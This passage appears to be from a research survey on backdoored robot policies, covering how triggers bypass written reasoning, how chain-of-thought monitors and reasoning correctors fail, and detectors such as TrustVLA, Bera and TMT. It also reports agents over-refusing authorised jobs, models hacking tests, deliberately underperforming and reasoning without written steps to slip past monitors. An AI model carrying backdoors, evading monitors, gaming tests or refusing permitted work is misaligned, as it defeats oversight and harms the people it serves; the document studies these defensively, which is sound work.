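To test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions the facts that influence its answers, researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how often the model reached a particular answer. If the model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts with the fact included and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct diagnoses, so the reasoning should mention it in at least 20% of them. To make sure the model needed written reasoning, they kept only cases in which it gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning.

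On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either one. Both influences were ordinary medical facts, not triggers, and the models were Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 language models. Still, the finding applies naturally to a cooking robot. The robot may need its written plan to find the ingredients, while a mug on the counter triggers the gripper to open through the direct path. The backdoor would then be at level 1 at most, where Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring fails.

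They expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 if the influence takes enough steps. A backdoor that required a robot to find a key, work out which drawer the key opens and hide what it takes from inside might reach level 3, but none of the VLA attacks described so far is close to that level.

#### Text that skips the reasoning or keeps it clean

Attacks on language models show the same problem. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors in these models, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call backdoors "associative" if they link a trigger directly to an output and bypass the reasoning. They point out that defences which look for faulty logic in the text then have nothing to inspect. Some of these backdoors make the model skip its reasoning altogether. In a model that normally writes several sentences of reasoning, the missing text would be a warning sign that simple software could detect.

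Researchers have also trained language models to act on a trigger while their visible reasoning shows no sign of the backdoor, so even a full and sensible explanation does not rule one out.

Monitoring does not need a complete record of the model's computation. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), it is enough that the model cannot reason about dangerous actions without the monitor catching it, even if other reasoning goes unstated. However, a robot with a backdoor can produce a dangerous action without stating any reasoning about it.

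### What a perfect reader would still miss

A monitor's overall detection rate depends on how many triggered rollouts leave something to read. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 triggered rollouts. In 40 the text reveals the behaviour, in 30 it contradicts the action, and in 30 it is harmless or absent. The monitor catches 95% of the revealing texts, 70% of the contradictions and none of the rest:

0.95 × 40 + 0.70 × 30 + 0 × 30 = 38 + 21 + 0 = 59

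A monitor that never missed a revealing text or a contradiction between text and action would catch 70 of the 100 rollouts. Better monitoring of the text could therefore catch at most 11 more rollouts, 9 of them through contradictions. To catch the other 30, the laboratory needs a method other than comparing text with action.

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how triggered robot behaviour divides between the three cases. The catch rates are plausible but somewhat generous. ReAgent averaged 81% for backdoors that changed the thoughts and 73% for those that changed only the commands. With those rates, the total caught would be about 54 instead of 59.

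How the texts split matters more than the monitor's catch rates. If only 10 texts revealed the behaviour and 20 contradicted the action, the same monitor would catch 23 or 24 rollouts, and a perfect one would catch 30. Neither would catch any rollouts from a model that writes nothing, which is the case in most of the VLA attacks studied so far.

The monitor's 59% average detection rate across the three cases can also be falsely reassuring, because it describes a mixture of attackers, and a robot's owner may face only one. That attacker can influence which case applies. If they train a backdoor that leaves the text harmless, the monitor will miss it every time, not 41% of the time.

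*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions, in order, that must all hold for monitoring to work, and recommends looking for the first one that fails. If a backdoored policy's stated reasoning is harmless, a condition fails before the monitor's skill matters, so a more capable monitor would not help.

### Whether stated reasoning is becoming more or less useful

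Reading language models' reasoning does catch real misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and have explained that they were transferring money because a website told them to. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks, but had mixed results with models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Developers now commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

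Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these is models' need to write out their reasoning. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

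*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it out. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

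Models' growing ability to reason without writing out their steps hardly affects the simplest robot backdoors, because a gripper reflex already needed no written steps in 2025. It matters more for models that plan for robots. If a planner can work out a ten-step errand without writing, a backdoor that once had to leave traces in the text may no longer have to. More triggered behaviour would then leave nothing for a reader to catch.

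Training might reverse some of the decline in how well reasoning can be monitored. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. The stage needs no monitor and no examples labelled as safe or unsafe. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

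A robot developer could try the same approach on a downloaded policy if the policy writes text. But the developer would have no examples with the trigger, so the training could make the text a better guide to the robot's ordinary actions without changing how the robot responds to a red mug.

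## Whether correcting the reasoning stops triggered behaviour

When a monitor finds a problem in a robot's stated reasoning, it can stop the robot, but then the task fails. Reasoning correction is meant to save the task by replacing the faulty text before the robot acts on it. If a robot clearing the table writes that it will carry the knife to the sofa, a corrector could change "sofa" to "sink" and let the robot continue, but this helps only if the robot then goes to the sink.

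### How correction works

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, built a corrector for computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Each step of the task goes as follows:

1. The agent looks at the screen and writes a thought, such as a plan to upload a folder to the code-sharing site GitHub.
2. The corrector intercepts the thought before the agent acts, and also receives the screenshot and the history of the task.
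3. The corrector writes a new thought, which might tell the agent to check the folder for sensitive files first.
4. The agent produces its action from the new thought.

Some agents write the thought and the action in a single output. For these agents, the software puts the corrected thought at the start of that output, and the agent continues from there.

The corrector is a fairly small vision-language model. The researchers trained it on 24,383 thoughts from a text-only simulation of a computer, because collecting real examples of deleted files and installed malware would be slow and dangerous. About 39% of these thoughts were safe, so that the corrector would not learn to treat every thought as unsafe.

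### Results for software agents

On RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, the six agents in the MirrorGuard study behaved unsafely in 47–67% of tasks without protection and in 6–19% with the corrector. The unsafe rate of ByteDance's UI-TARS agent fell from 66.5% to 13.0%, compared with 53.9% under GuardAgent, an earlier defence that blocks suspicious actions. The corrector's training mattered more than its size. When a general model about ten times larger did the correcting, with the same instructions but no special training, the unsafe rates were 48–58%.

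The corrector also wrongly refused fewer harmless tasks than GuardAgent, an average of 5.1% compared with 22.2%. However, each agent attempted only 39 harmless tasks, so 5.1% is two tasks. The researchers counted refusals instead of completed tasks because the agents rarely finished these tasks even without a defence. The result therefore shows that correction seldom causes wrongful refusals, but it doesn't show whether corrected agents can complete harmless tasks.

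*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on matched versions of the same job, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden jobs but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. The study also tested a corrector, called a thought aligner, that steers the agent away from forbidden actions and back to work after a needless refusal.

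Across ten agents, the aligner raised completion of authorised jobs by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of forbidden jobs by 5.4 points. With the aligner, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of authorised jobs and still blocked 99.5% of forbidden ones, but its safety score over all versions of the jobs fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Correction can also do harm. When the researchers used an untrained model to rewrite GPT-5.5's thoughts, the share of forbidden jobs the agent blocked fell to 87.6%.

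Neither study tested a robot or a backdoored model. The dangers came from harmful requests, deceptive material on the screen and the agents' own mistakes, which an agent usually writes about before acting. MirrorGuard depends on this because it treats unsafe behaviour as an error in the reasoning. Such a corrector would probably have something to correct in the reasoning of the simulated household robots that wrote about a "KNIFE law", but not in that of a robot that writes "continue with the task" and then opens its gripper. The thought aligner would have particular difficulty with the latter robot because it rewrites the thought without receiving the details of the action.

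### Putting correct reasoning into a robot

The idea of steering an agent through its thoughts predates these correctors. *Thought Cloning* (2023) describes an agent that learned, by imitating human thinking, to write thoughts as it acted. When the researchers gave it correct thoughts, it performed almost perfectly in nearly all of its test environments.

A year later, *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reported a similar test on a real robot arm, which produced the rise from 32% to 80% described earlier. A person could interrupt the arm once per rollout with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. Two policies that write no reasoning, OpenVLA and Google's RT-2-X, got the same kind of help through their instructions but benefited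 less. The paper also notes the risk that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although its robot's reasoning and actions usually agreed.

Trinh and colleagues measured the effect of correction more precisely in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every ten motions, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. To make a text wrong, they replaced each object name with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They did this to the instruction, the reasoning, both or neither, and ran 600 simulated rollouts in each of these four conditions.

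| Instruction | Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with the objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct text put in | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, which test correction, the robot received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. To get the correct reasoning for the last row, the researchers gave the model the right instruction and the current image, kept the reasoning it wrote and discarded the motions. They then ran the model again with the wrong instruction and the saved reasoning, so the right instruction could affect the arm's motions only through that reasoning.

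Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, a little over half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. Success rose on all ten tasks. The image in LIBERO-Goal does not show which task to do, so text that only repeated the image would have made no difference.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from zero to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

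In the second row, wrong reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct, so anyone who can rewrite a robot's reasoning can also mislead the robot. But the arm still did the right task about three-quarters of the time, so the wrong text often didn't change what it did.

The text may have more influence on the robot when it fits the image. The researchers looked closely at five rollouts of the stove task with swapped reasoning. In three, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it. Five rollouts are only weak evidence for this pattern.

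### Why the robot recovered only partly

With correct reasoning in place, success was still 38.0 points below normal, which contradicted the assumption that the reasoning text almost entirely determines which object the robot goes for. Based on that assumption, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5–15 points before running this condition.

The researchers give three possible causes for the missing 38 points, which their experiment cannot separate. The wrong instruction may still influence the arm directly. The robot may also do worse whenever two texts disagree, whichever one is right. Inserting the text may itself cause some failures, because it leaves duplicate markers around the reasoning that the model does not normally receive. In a check at a single moment, reinserting the model's own text changed its next motion only slightly, but nobody measured the effect over whole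 rollouts.

The 47.8-point gain also may not come entirely from the correct reasoning. It replaced wrong reasoning, and removing that alone might have helped. Running the robot with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would show how much the removal contributed.

The model in this experiment had no backdoor, and the researchers introduced the error through the instruction. A trained response to a trigger may override any text. The 59.3% result is therefore evidence that text can steer this robot, but not of how often correcting the reasoning would stop triggered behaviour.

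### What correction can and cannot reach

A trigger's influence through the text and its influence along the direct path add up to its total effect. Let h(x, r) be the probability of the harmful action when the camera image is x and the reasoning is r. Write x₀ and x₁ for the image without and with the trigger, and r₀ and r₁ for the text the model writes in each case. The trigger's total effect is then

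h(x₁, r₁) − h(x₀, r₀) = [h(x₁, r₁) − h(x₁, r₀)] + [h(x₁, r₀) − h(x₀, r₀)]

When a corrector restores the normal text, the first bracket disappears, but the second remains because the trigger is still in the image.

Suppose one backdoor works mainly by changing the robot's plan, and another makes the gripper open while the text stays normal. With invented but plausible numbers, the sum looks like this:

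| Backdoor | Harmful action with the trigger | After restoring the normal text | Without the trigger | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the plan | 90% | 10% | 2% | 80 of 88 points |
| Opens the gripper | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0 of 98 points |

A corrector could also write stronger text than normal, such as "keep the gripper closed until the cup is over the plate". At best, it can lower h(x₁, r) to its minimum over all possible texts r. A forceful sentence might suppress the backdoor if the part of the model that produces the motions still uses the text while the trigger is visible, but no wording will help if that part has learned to ignore the text then. A corrector that doesn't know the trigger also has no reason to add such a sentence when the mug appears, so it would have to include the sentence all the time.

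The DeepThinkVLA results suggest that correction may be weaker against a trigger than against a wrong instruction. In an earlier set of runs, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal, where the image leaves the task open, but by only 3.2–6.2 points in the other three suites, where the image shows more of the task. The text mattered less when the image indicated more of what to do, and a backdoor trigger is a cue in the image that the model has learned to act on.

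In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, a related study by the same group, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) added random noise to DeepThinkVLA's camera images and compared its success with and without written reasoning. The difference was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Noise is not a trigger, and it hardly affected this model, but the result doesn't support the idea that writing out a plan filters out disturbances in the camera images.

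Correcting the reasoning would be certain to stop triggered behaviour only if the image could affect the policy's action solely through the text, as in the ideal driving model of Foutter and colleagues. As explained earlier, a robot arm that worked this way could hardly grasp a cup. A developer could get closer to the ideal by passing only a few exact quantities from the image to the motors, such as a box around the target, and correcting those. If any other information about the image reached the motors, the image could again affect the action directly.

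#### Text that arrives too late or not at all

Correction is also limited by how often the robot updates its written reasoning. The embodied chain-of-thought robot had to generate about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA, so the researchers saved time by keeping parts of the reasoning fixed for several steps. If a red mug comes into view just after the robot has written its plan, its next motions respond to the new image, but a corrector has only the old text to check until the robot writes again.

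Some robot models learn from reasoning text but write none when they run. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a model trained on nearly a million recordings with reasoning text. The researchers sometimes left the text out during training so that the finished model could produce its motions directly. It completed 86.9% of the tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. A model like this may keep the benefit of the reasoning, but it writes no reasoning for a corrector to edit.

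### Keeping the plan and choosing the action

If the plan is right and the motion is wrong, it makes more sense to change the motion than the plan. Wu and colleagues take this approach in *Do What You Say*. They fine-tuned π0 to write a short plan before it moves, and found that its plans for familiar tasks were always correct. Most failures came from motions that did not carry out the plan.

Their method, called SEAL, leaves the plan alone and checks what several possible motions would lead to:

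1. The robot writes the next part of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. The policy generates ten candidate sequences of motions for it.
3. A simulator predicts what the scene would look like after each sequence.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan and answers yes or no.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

None of the policies in the SEAL tests had a backdoor. SEAL completed 94–97% of familiar tasks in simulation. After changes to the camera angle and background, it completed 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

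#### When it would catch a trigger

Suppose the plan says to pick up the soup, but a packet of cookies on the table makes the arm reach for the cookies. The predicted image would show the cookies in the gripper, and GPT-4o should reject it. Unlike a corrector, SEAL acts on the final motion, so it can stop behaviour that never appeared in the text.

The robot then needs another motion to carry out, and all ten candidates come from the same backdoored policy. If the backdoor takes over each candidate independently with a probability of 90%, all ten are bad 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99%, all ten are bad 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot succeed when no candidate is good. A developer could make the robot stop in that case, which would turn SEAL into an alarm. The alarm would also go off whenever an ordinary policy produced no good candidate, for example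 after someone moved the camera.

#### When the plan, the prediction or the judge fails too

SEAL treats the plan as correct. If the trigger changes the plan to "pick up the cookies", SEAL will look for the motion that does this most reliably, which helps the attacker. Separately comparing the plan with the instruction might catch the change, but only if it is obvious.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* tested a simple check of this kind, which mainly compares the objects named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with those in the instruction. The check almost perfectly detected plans in which the researchers had swapped the object names, with an AUC of 0.996. When they instead disturbed the camera image enough to cut the success rate from 93.0% to 55.8%, the AUC was 0.55, close to guessing. According to Trinh and colleagues, the plan and the motion both come from the same disturbed image, so they change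 together and leave little disagreement to detect. A judge that looked at the scene directly might do better than a comparison of names.

The prediction can also fail. SEAL's tests used the benchmark's own simulator, which predicts the result of each motion almost exactly. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. If the copy lacks the red mug, the policy may behave perfectly in the simulation. The robot would still be safe if it carried out the approved motions exactly as recorded. But if it consulted the policy again on the way, with the real mug in view, the approval would no longer apply. A learned world model could also have its own backdoor.

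The judge, GPT-4o, can also miss harmful behaviour because, to save time, it receives only the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the plan. It would pass an arm that knocks into someone's hand and then puts the soup in the basket, or one that squeezes a fragile object too hard without visibly breaking it. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o makes mistakes when judging fine contact between the gripper and an object, and when one object hides another.

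SEAL therefore suits backdoors that leave the plan intact but produce a visibly wrong result, while correcting the reasoning suits those that work by changing the plan. A robot could use both, but neither would stop a trigger that left the plan normal and caused harm on the way to the right result.

### The missing test

Literature searches found no test of correcting a backdoored robot policy's written reasoning. Researchers could run one using the four conditions from Trinh and colleagues. They would plant a backdoor in a copy of DeepThinkVLA and run each condition twice, once with the trigger object on the table and once without it.

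The original experiment inserted correct text only when the robot had been given a wrong instruction. The owner of a backdoored robot would normally have given the right one, so the test also needs a condition with the right instruction. The table shows what each pair of runs would measure.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | Normal performance | Strength of the backdoor |
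| Correct | Objects swapped | Harm from wrong text | Whether wrong text still matters |
| Objects swapped | The model's own | Harm from a wrong instruction | Whether the backdoor overrides any instruction |
| Objects swapped | Correct text put in | How far text repairs an instruction | Whether text can still steer the arm |
| Correct | Correct text put in | Harm from the insertion method | Whether correction stops the backdoor |

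The correct text would have to come from an image without the trigger, since the trigger could otherwise affect it. A simulator makes this easy because it can show the same scene with and without the mug. The researchers would also need to run an untampered model with the mug in view, to check whether the mug itself gets in the arm's way.

Tests of whether correcting the reasoning stops triggered behaviour should count how often the robot reaches the attacker's goal as well as how often it fails its intended task. Trinh and colleagues scored only the intended task, so their totals do not show how many failures came from the robot pursuing the wrong object. This matters for backdoors because a correction that turned a successful attack into a harmless failure would still be useful.

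The most interesting comparison is between the first and last rows of the table, with the trigger present. If the robot reaches the attacker's goal in 80% of rollouts with its own text and in 75% with the correct text, correction has removed only 5 percentage points, so the backdoor acts mostly through the direct path. If the rate falls to 10%, the backdoor acts mostly through the text. The result would probably depend on the backdoor, so the test should include one that changes the stated plan and one that leaves it normal.

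The experiment would require little computing. Trinh and colleagues used about 140 GPU-hours for their whole study, including the checks.

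## Detecting a trigger from the input and the model's internal state

A trigger that acts along the direct path can leave the robot's written reasoning unchanged, but it can't change the robot's motion without changing some of the intermediate numbers the network calculates from the camera image. A defender with white-box access can record these numbers during clean rollouts, learn their usual range and raise an alarm when they leave it. This works even for a policy that writes no text, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

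The network's internal state also changes for harmless reasons, such as a new object on the table or an unfamiliar task. A backdoor may produce a fairly ordinary internal state. If a trigger makes the arm fetch the cookies instead of the soup, the state may resemble that of a robot whose user asked for cookies.

Anthropic monitors internal activity in its language models too. However, its interpretability team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

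### Checking only the input

Some defences examine or alter only the policy's input. Li and colleagues tried several against BackdoorVLA, their attack, which uses both an object and a word as triggers. With no defence, OpenVLA reached the attacker's goal in about 76% of triggered rollouts. Adding noise to the camera image or making small random changes to the instruction did not change that figure. Using a language model to check the instruction for triggers lowered it to 54.7%.

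*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested a defence from 2022 that cleans the screen images a game-playing agent receives. The defence learns from clean images which patterns of pixels normally occur, then removes everything else. In Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner of the screen but left a trigger that looked like a missing brick. Missing bricks are common in Breakout, so the trigger fitted the patterns the defence had learned, even though that particular gap could not arise in normal play. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

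### Counting unusual neurons

In the same 2024 study, the researchers then looked for signs of a trigger in the policy network's internal activity. They used the grid game of Ashcraft and Karra, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted each neuron's range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which contains 96% of its normal values.

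The detector counts how many neurons are outside their range and raises an alarm if the count passes a limit. In clean play, each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time, so typically two or three of the 64 are outside at any moment. If a trigger pushes 20 of them outside, the jump is easy to detect even though every square on the screen looks normal.

The best version flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. However, the researchers picked it by comparing nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm limits on data that included triggered episodes, which a defender would not have. Most of the nine sets had an AUC above 0.95, so the signal was strong, but a defender might set a worse limit. All the episodes came from one game, so the test did not show how well the detector would work on a different task.

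### Scoring uncertainty across the image

A VLA has far more neurons than this agent, so Fu and colleagues condense its internal state into a measure of uncertainty. OpenVLA divides the camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and represents each patch as a visual token, a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates.

Their detector, TrustVLA, takes each token at each layer and passes it through the part of the model that scores possible next words. It converts the scores into positive numbers and adds them up to get the token's total evidence, E. The token's uncertainty is then

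u = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of words in the model's vocabulary. More evidence means less uncertainty. The researchers do not treat u as a true probability, only as a quantity to compare with clean rollouts.

In BadVLA and INFUSE, the trigger tends to make uncertainty similar across the whole image. The researchers attribute this to the trigger pushing many tokens in the same direction, which raises their evidence together. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words, and two patches have total evidence of 4 and 36. Their uncertainties are 4/12 = 0.33 and 4/44 = 0.09. If a trigger multiplies both totals by ten, the uncertainties become 4/48 = 0.08 and 4/368 = 0.01, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.24 to 0.07.

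The score adds three components:

R = collapse + evidence + early spread

The first component of TrustVLA's score is high when uncertainty is unusually low, the second when evidence is unusually high, and the third when uncertainty varies unusually widely between patches in the first layer. TrustVLA measures each quantity against its normal variation in clean rollouts. It weights the components equally because learning better weights would require triggered examples. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a high percentile of the scores from clean rollouts plus a safety margin.

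#### Finding the trigger and painting it out

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the part of the image that caused it:

1. It compares how much attention each patch receives in the late layers and in the network as a whole. Attention is the weight the network gives one token when it updates the others. The patches whose share rises most become candidates.
2. It forms small regions around these candidates, each covering at most 16 patches, or about 6% of the image.
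3. It masks each region in turn and recalculates R.
4. It discards every region whose masking fails to bring R back below the threshold. From the rest, it chooses one that lowers R a lot for its size.
5. It fills in the chosen region to match its surroundings, a step called inpainting, and the policy acts on the repaired image.

If no region passes, the robot should stop. The masking test is needed because the model also attends to the object the robot is supposed to pick up. In a separate experiment on BadVLA, the robot completed 74.0% of triggered rollouts when the region was chosen by attention alone and 88.4% with the full search.

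#### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues ran 500 clean and 500 triggered rollouts in each of the four LIBERO suites, for each attack.

| | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered rollouts flagged | 1,989 of 2,000 (99.5%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) |
| Clean rollouts flagged | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Triggered tasks completed without a defence | 0% | 0% |
| Triggered tasks completed with TrustVLA, by suite | 84.0–97.6% | 86.6–97.4% |
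| Average share of clean success still lost | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Compressing the images or adding noise to them left both attacks fully effective. In simulation, the trigger cut π0.5's success rate to 0.6% or less, and TrustVLA's repair raised it to 60.6–90.8%, depending on the suite.

The detector missed only 11 triggered rollouts, so most of the remaining losses came from the repair. When the researchers gave the system the trigger's true position, OpenVLA completed 96.1% of tasks under BadVLA, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA had to find it. In a smaller check on the longest tasks, all five failures with the trigger came from two tasks: putting a mug and a pudding by a plate, and putting a book in a narrow compartment. These scenes are cluttered, so the repair can easily cover something the robot needs.

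The detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 rollouts, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The detector also had clean data from the same set of tasks, and false alarms become common with less data. In a test on recorded internal measurements, the false alarm rate was 17.2% when the detector was calibrated on five clean samples and 2.5% with 40.

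A much simpler detector that measured distance from the clean average also caught every triggered sample in that test. Its false alarm rate was 37.0% with five clean samples and 3.0% with 40. Detecting these two attacks is therefore not very hard with enough clean data. TrustVLA's main contribution is finding the trigger so the robot can continue its task.

BadVLA may be unusually easy to detect because it is designed to make the model's representation of a triggered image very different from normal. A backdoor learned from sensible demonstrations is not designed to create that difference.

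Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a compact part of the image. If the trigger is a word, the arm's starting position or a tint over the whole picture, there is no small region to paint out. They intend the robot to stop in such cases, but it will do so only if the score rises.

### Rebuilding suspicious parts of the image

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) described a similar repair, called Bera, five months earlier. The two teams share three members. In the backdoored models that Li and Fu's team studied, the trigger changed attention little in the early layers but shifted it from the task object to the trigger in the later ones.

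Bera first collects visual tokens from about a fifth of the successful clean rollouts. It calculates their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the numbers in a token normally vary and how they vary together. For a new token b, it then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

This measures distance relative to normal variation. If one number in the token usually varies by about 1, another usually varies by about 10, and the two vary independently, a departure of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first and 0.25 for the second.

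Bera treats a token as suspicious only if it is far from the clean average and among those that receive the most attention in the later layers. It removes the matching parts of the image, and a separate network rebuilds them from what remains. The average of clean success and resistance to the attack was 87.5% with rebuilding, compared with 68.3% when the suspicious tokens were only blanked out.

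In tests on physical robots, Bera cut the share of triggered trials that ended in the attacker's unsafe motion from at least 90% to 3–13%. Success on trials without the trigger fell by no more than one trial in 30. Bera was less reliable at restoring the correct motion. On DexGraspVLA, a model for robots with dexterous hands, the robot did the right task in an average of 74.2% of triggered trials.

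Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap trigger than against a checkerboard or a circular block. The task was to grasp a drinks can, and Li, Fu and colleagues suggest that the cap was harder to detect because it fitted in with the scene. A much simpler defence had the same problem with the missing brick in Breakout.

### Scoring the input and the steps between layers

TrustVLA and Bera both look for a suspicious patch of the image. *TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector that does not need to locate the trigger and is meant to work on tasks for which the defender has no clean rollouts. It uses two scores, "token manifold" and "latent transition", which give TMT its name. The detector only raises an alarm, but the paper also proposes a way to retrain the policy.

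The first score measures whether the tokens entering the main network look like clean ones. During training, the researchers mix clean tokens X with random noise and train a small network f to predict the noise minus the tokens. At test time, f receives the tokens with no noise mixed in. Because the noise averages to zero, the best prediction is then −X, and adding X to it should give roughly zero:

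token score = ‖X + f(X, c)‖² / (N × d)

N is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each token, and c is the average token from the policy's previous query, which gives f context. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose a token has only two numbers, (2, 1), and f outputs (−1.9, −1). The sum is (0.1, 0) and the score is 0.01/2 = 0.005. For an unfamiliar token (5, −3), f might output (−3, 1). The sum is (2, −2) and the score is 8/2 = 4. Because f was trained only on clean tokens, it tends to make larger errors on others, although in principle it could reverse the sign of any token correctly.

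The second score measures whether the network processes the tokens in the usual way. Let H be the tokens at one layer and H′ the tokens at the next. The change between them, scaled by its normal size σ, is

Δ = (H′ − H) / σ

A second small network, g, learns from clean rollouts to predict Δ from H. The score averages the errors of the K tokens it predicts worst:

transition score = sum of ‖g(H) − Δ‖² over the K worst tokens / (K × d)

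Using only the worst tokens keeps a trigger that affects just a few tokens from being averaged out. TMT raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, and both thresholds come from clean rollouts.

TMT calculates the transition score for only one pair of neighbouring layers. To choose the pair, the defender runs the policy on familiar tasks until the token score flags a rollout and the errors between layers confirm that it is unusual. *TMT* calls this a "score-confirmed incident" because the detector's own statistics confirm it and nobody has to label the rollout as an attack. TMT then monitors the pair where the errors stood out most.

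### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested the detector on backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT. They trained the detector on clean rollouts from three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, the suite with the longest tasks, and tested it on other tasks in the suite. The trigger for BadVLA was a white patch, and the trigger for GoBA was Zhou and colleagues' toxic-warning box, which the robot picks up instead of doing its task. DropVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper, needed both a red dot in the image and the word "carefully" in the instruction.

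They compared TMT with ten other methods. STRIP, TeCo, DeDe and DUP-MS detect backdoors in image or language models, and TrustVLA is the only one of the ten designed for VLAs. The other five, from Deep SVDD to FIPER in the table, detect anomalies or robot failures, and the researchers adapted them to detect backdoors. Each cell gives the detection rate (%), the false alarm rate (%) and the AUC.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
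|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6 / 0.0 / 0.77 | 4.0 / 0.0 / 0.94 | 0.8 / 2.0 / 0.75 |
| TeCo | 0.6 / 7.7 / 0.25 | 5.7 / 0.9 / 0.66 | 6.0 / 1.6 / 0.67 |
| DeDe | 0.6 / 3.4 / 0.54 | 2.0 / 6.9 / 0.63 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.37 |
| DUP-MS | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.00 | 4.9 / 0.0 / 0.84 | 1.6 / 2.0 / 0.57 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 / 1.00 | 18.0 / 50.9 / 0.27 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.48 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.0 / 43.7 / 0.03 | 42.9 / 42.9 / 0.34 | 20.0 / 16.8 / 0.64 |
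| RND | 1.4 / 8.6 / 0.45 | 0.6 / 37.4 / 0.19 | 16.8 / 30.4 / 0.59 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 / 4.0 / 1.00 | 15.1 / 0.3 / 0.63 | 22.8 / 0.0 / 0.72 |
| LogpZO | 0.0 / 2.9 / 0.50 | 0.3 / 41.4 / 0.14 | 10.0 / 40.0 / 0.32 |
| FIPER | 0.0 / 1.7 / 0.00 | 5.1 / 1.1 / 0.30 | 26.0 / 0.0 / 0.96 |
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 / 1.00 | 83.4 / 8.6 / 0.98 | 73.6 / 0.0 / 1.00 |

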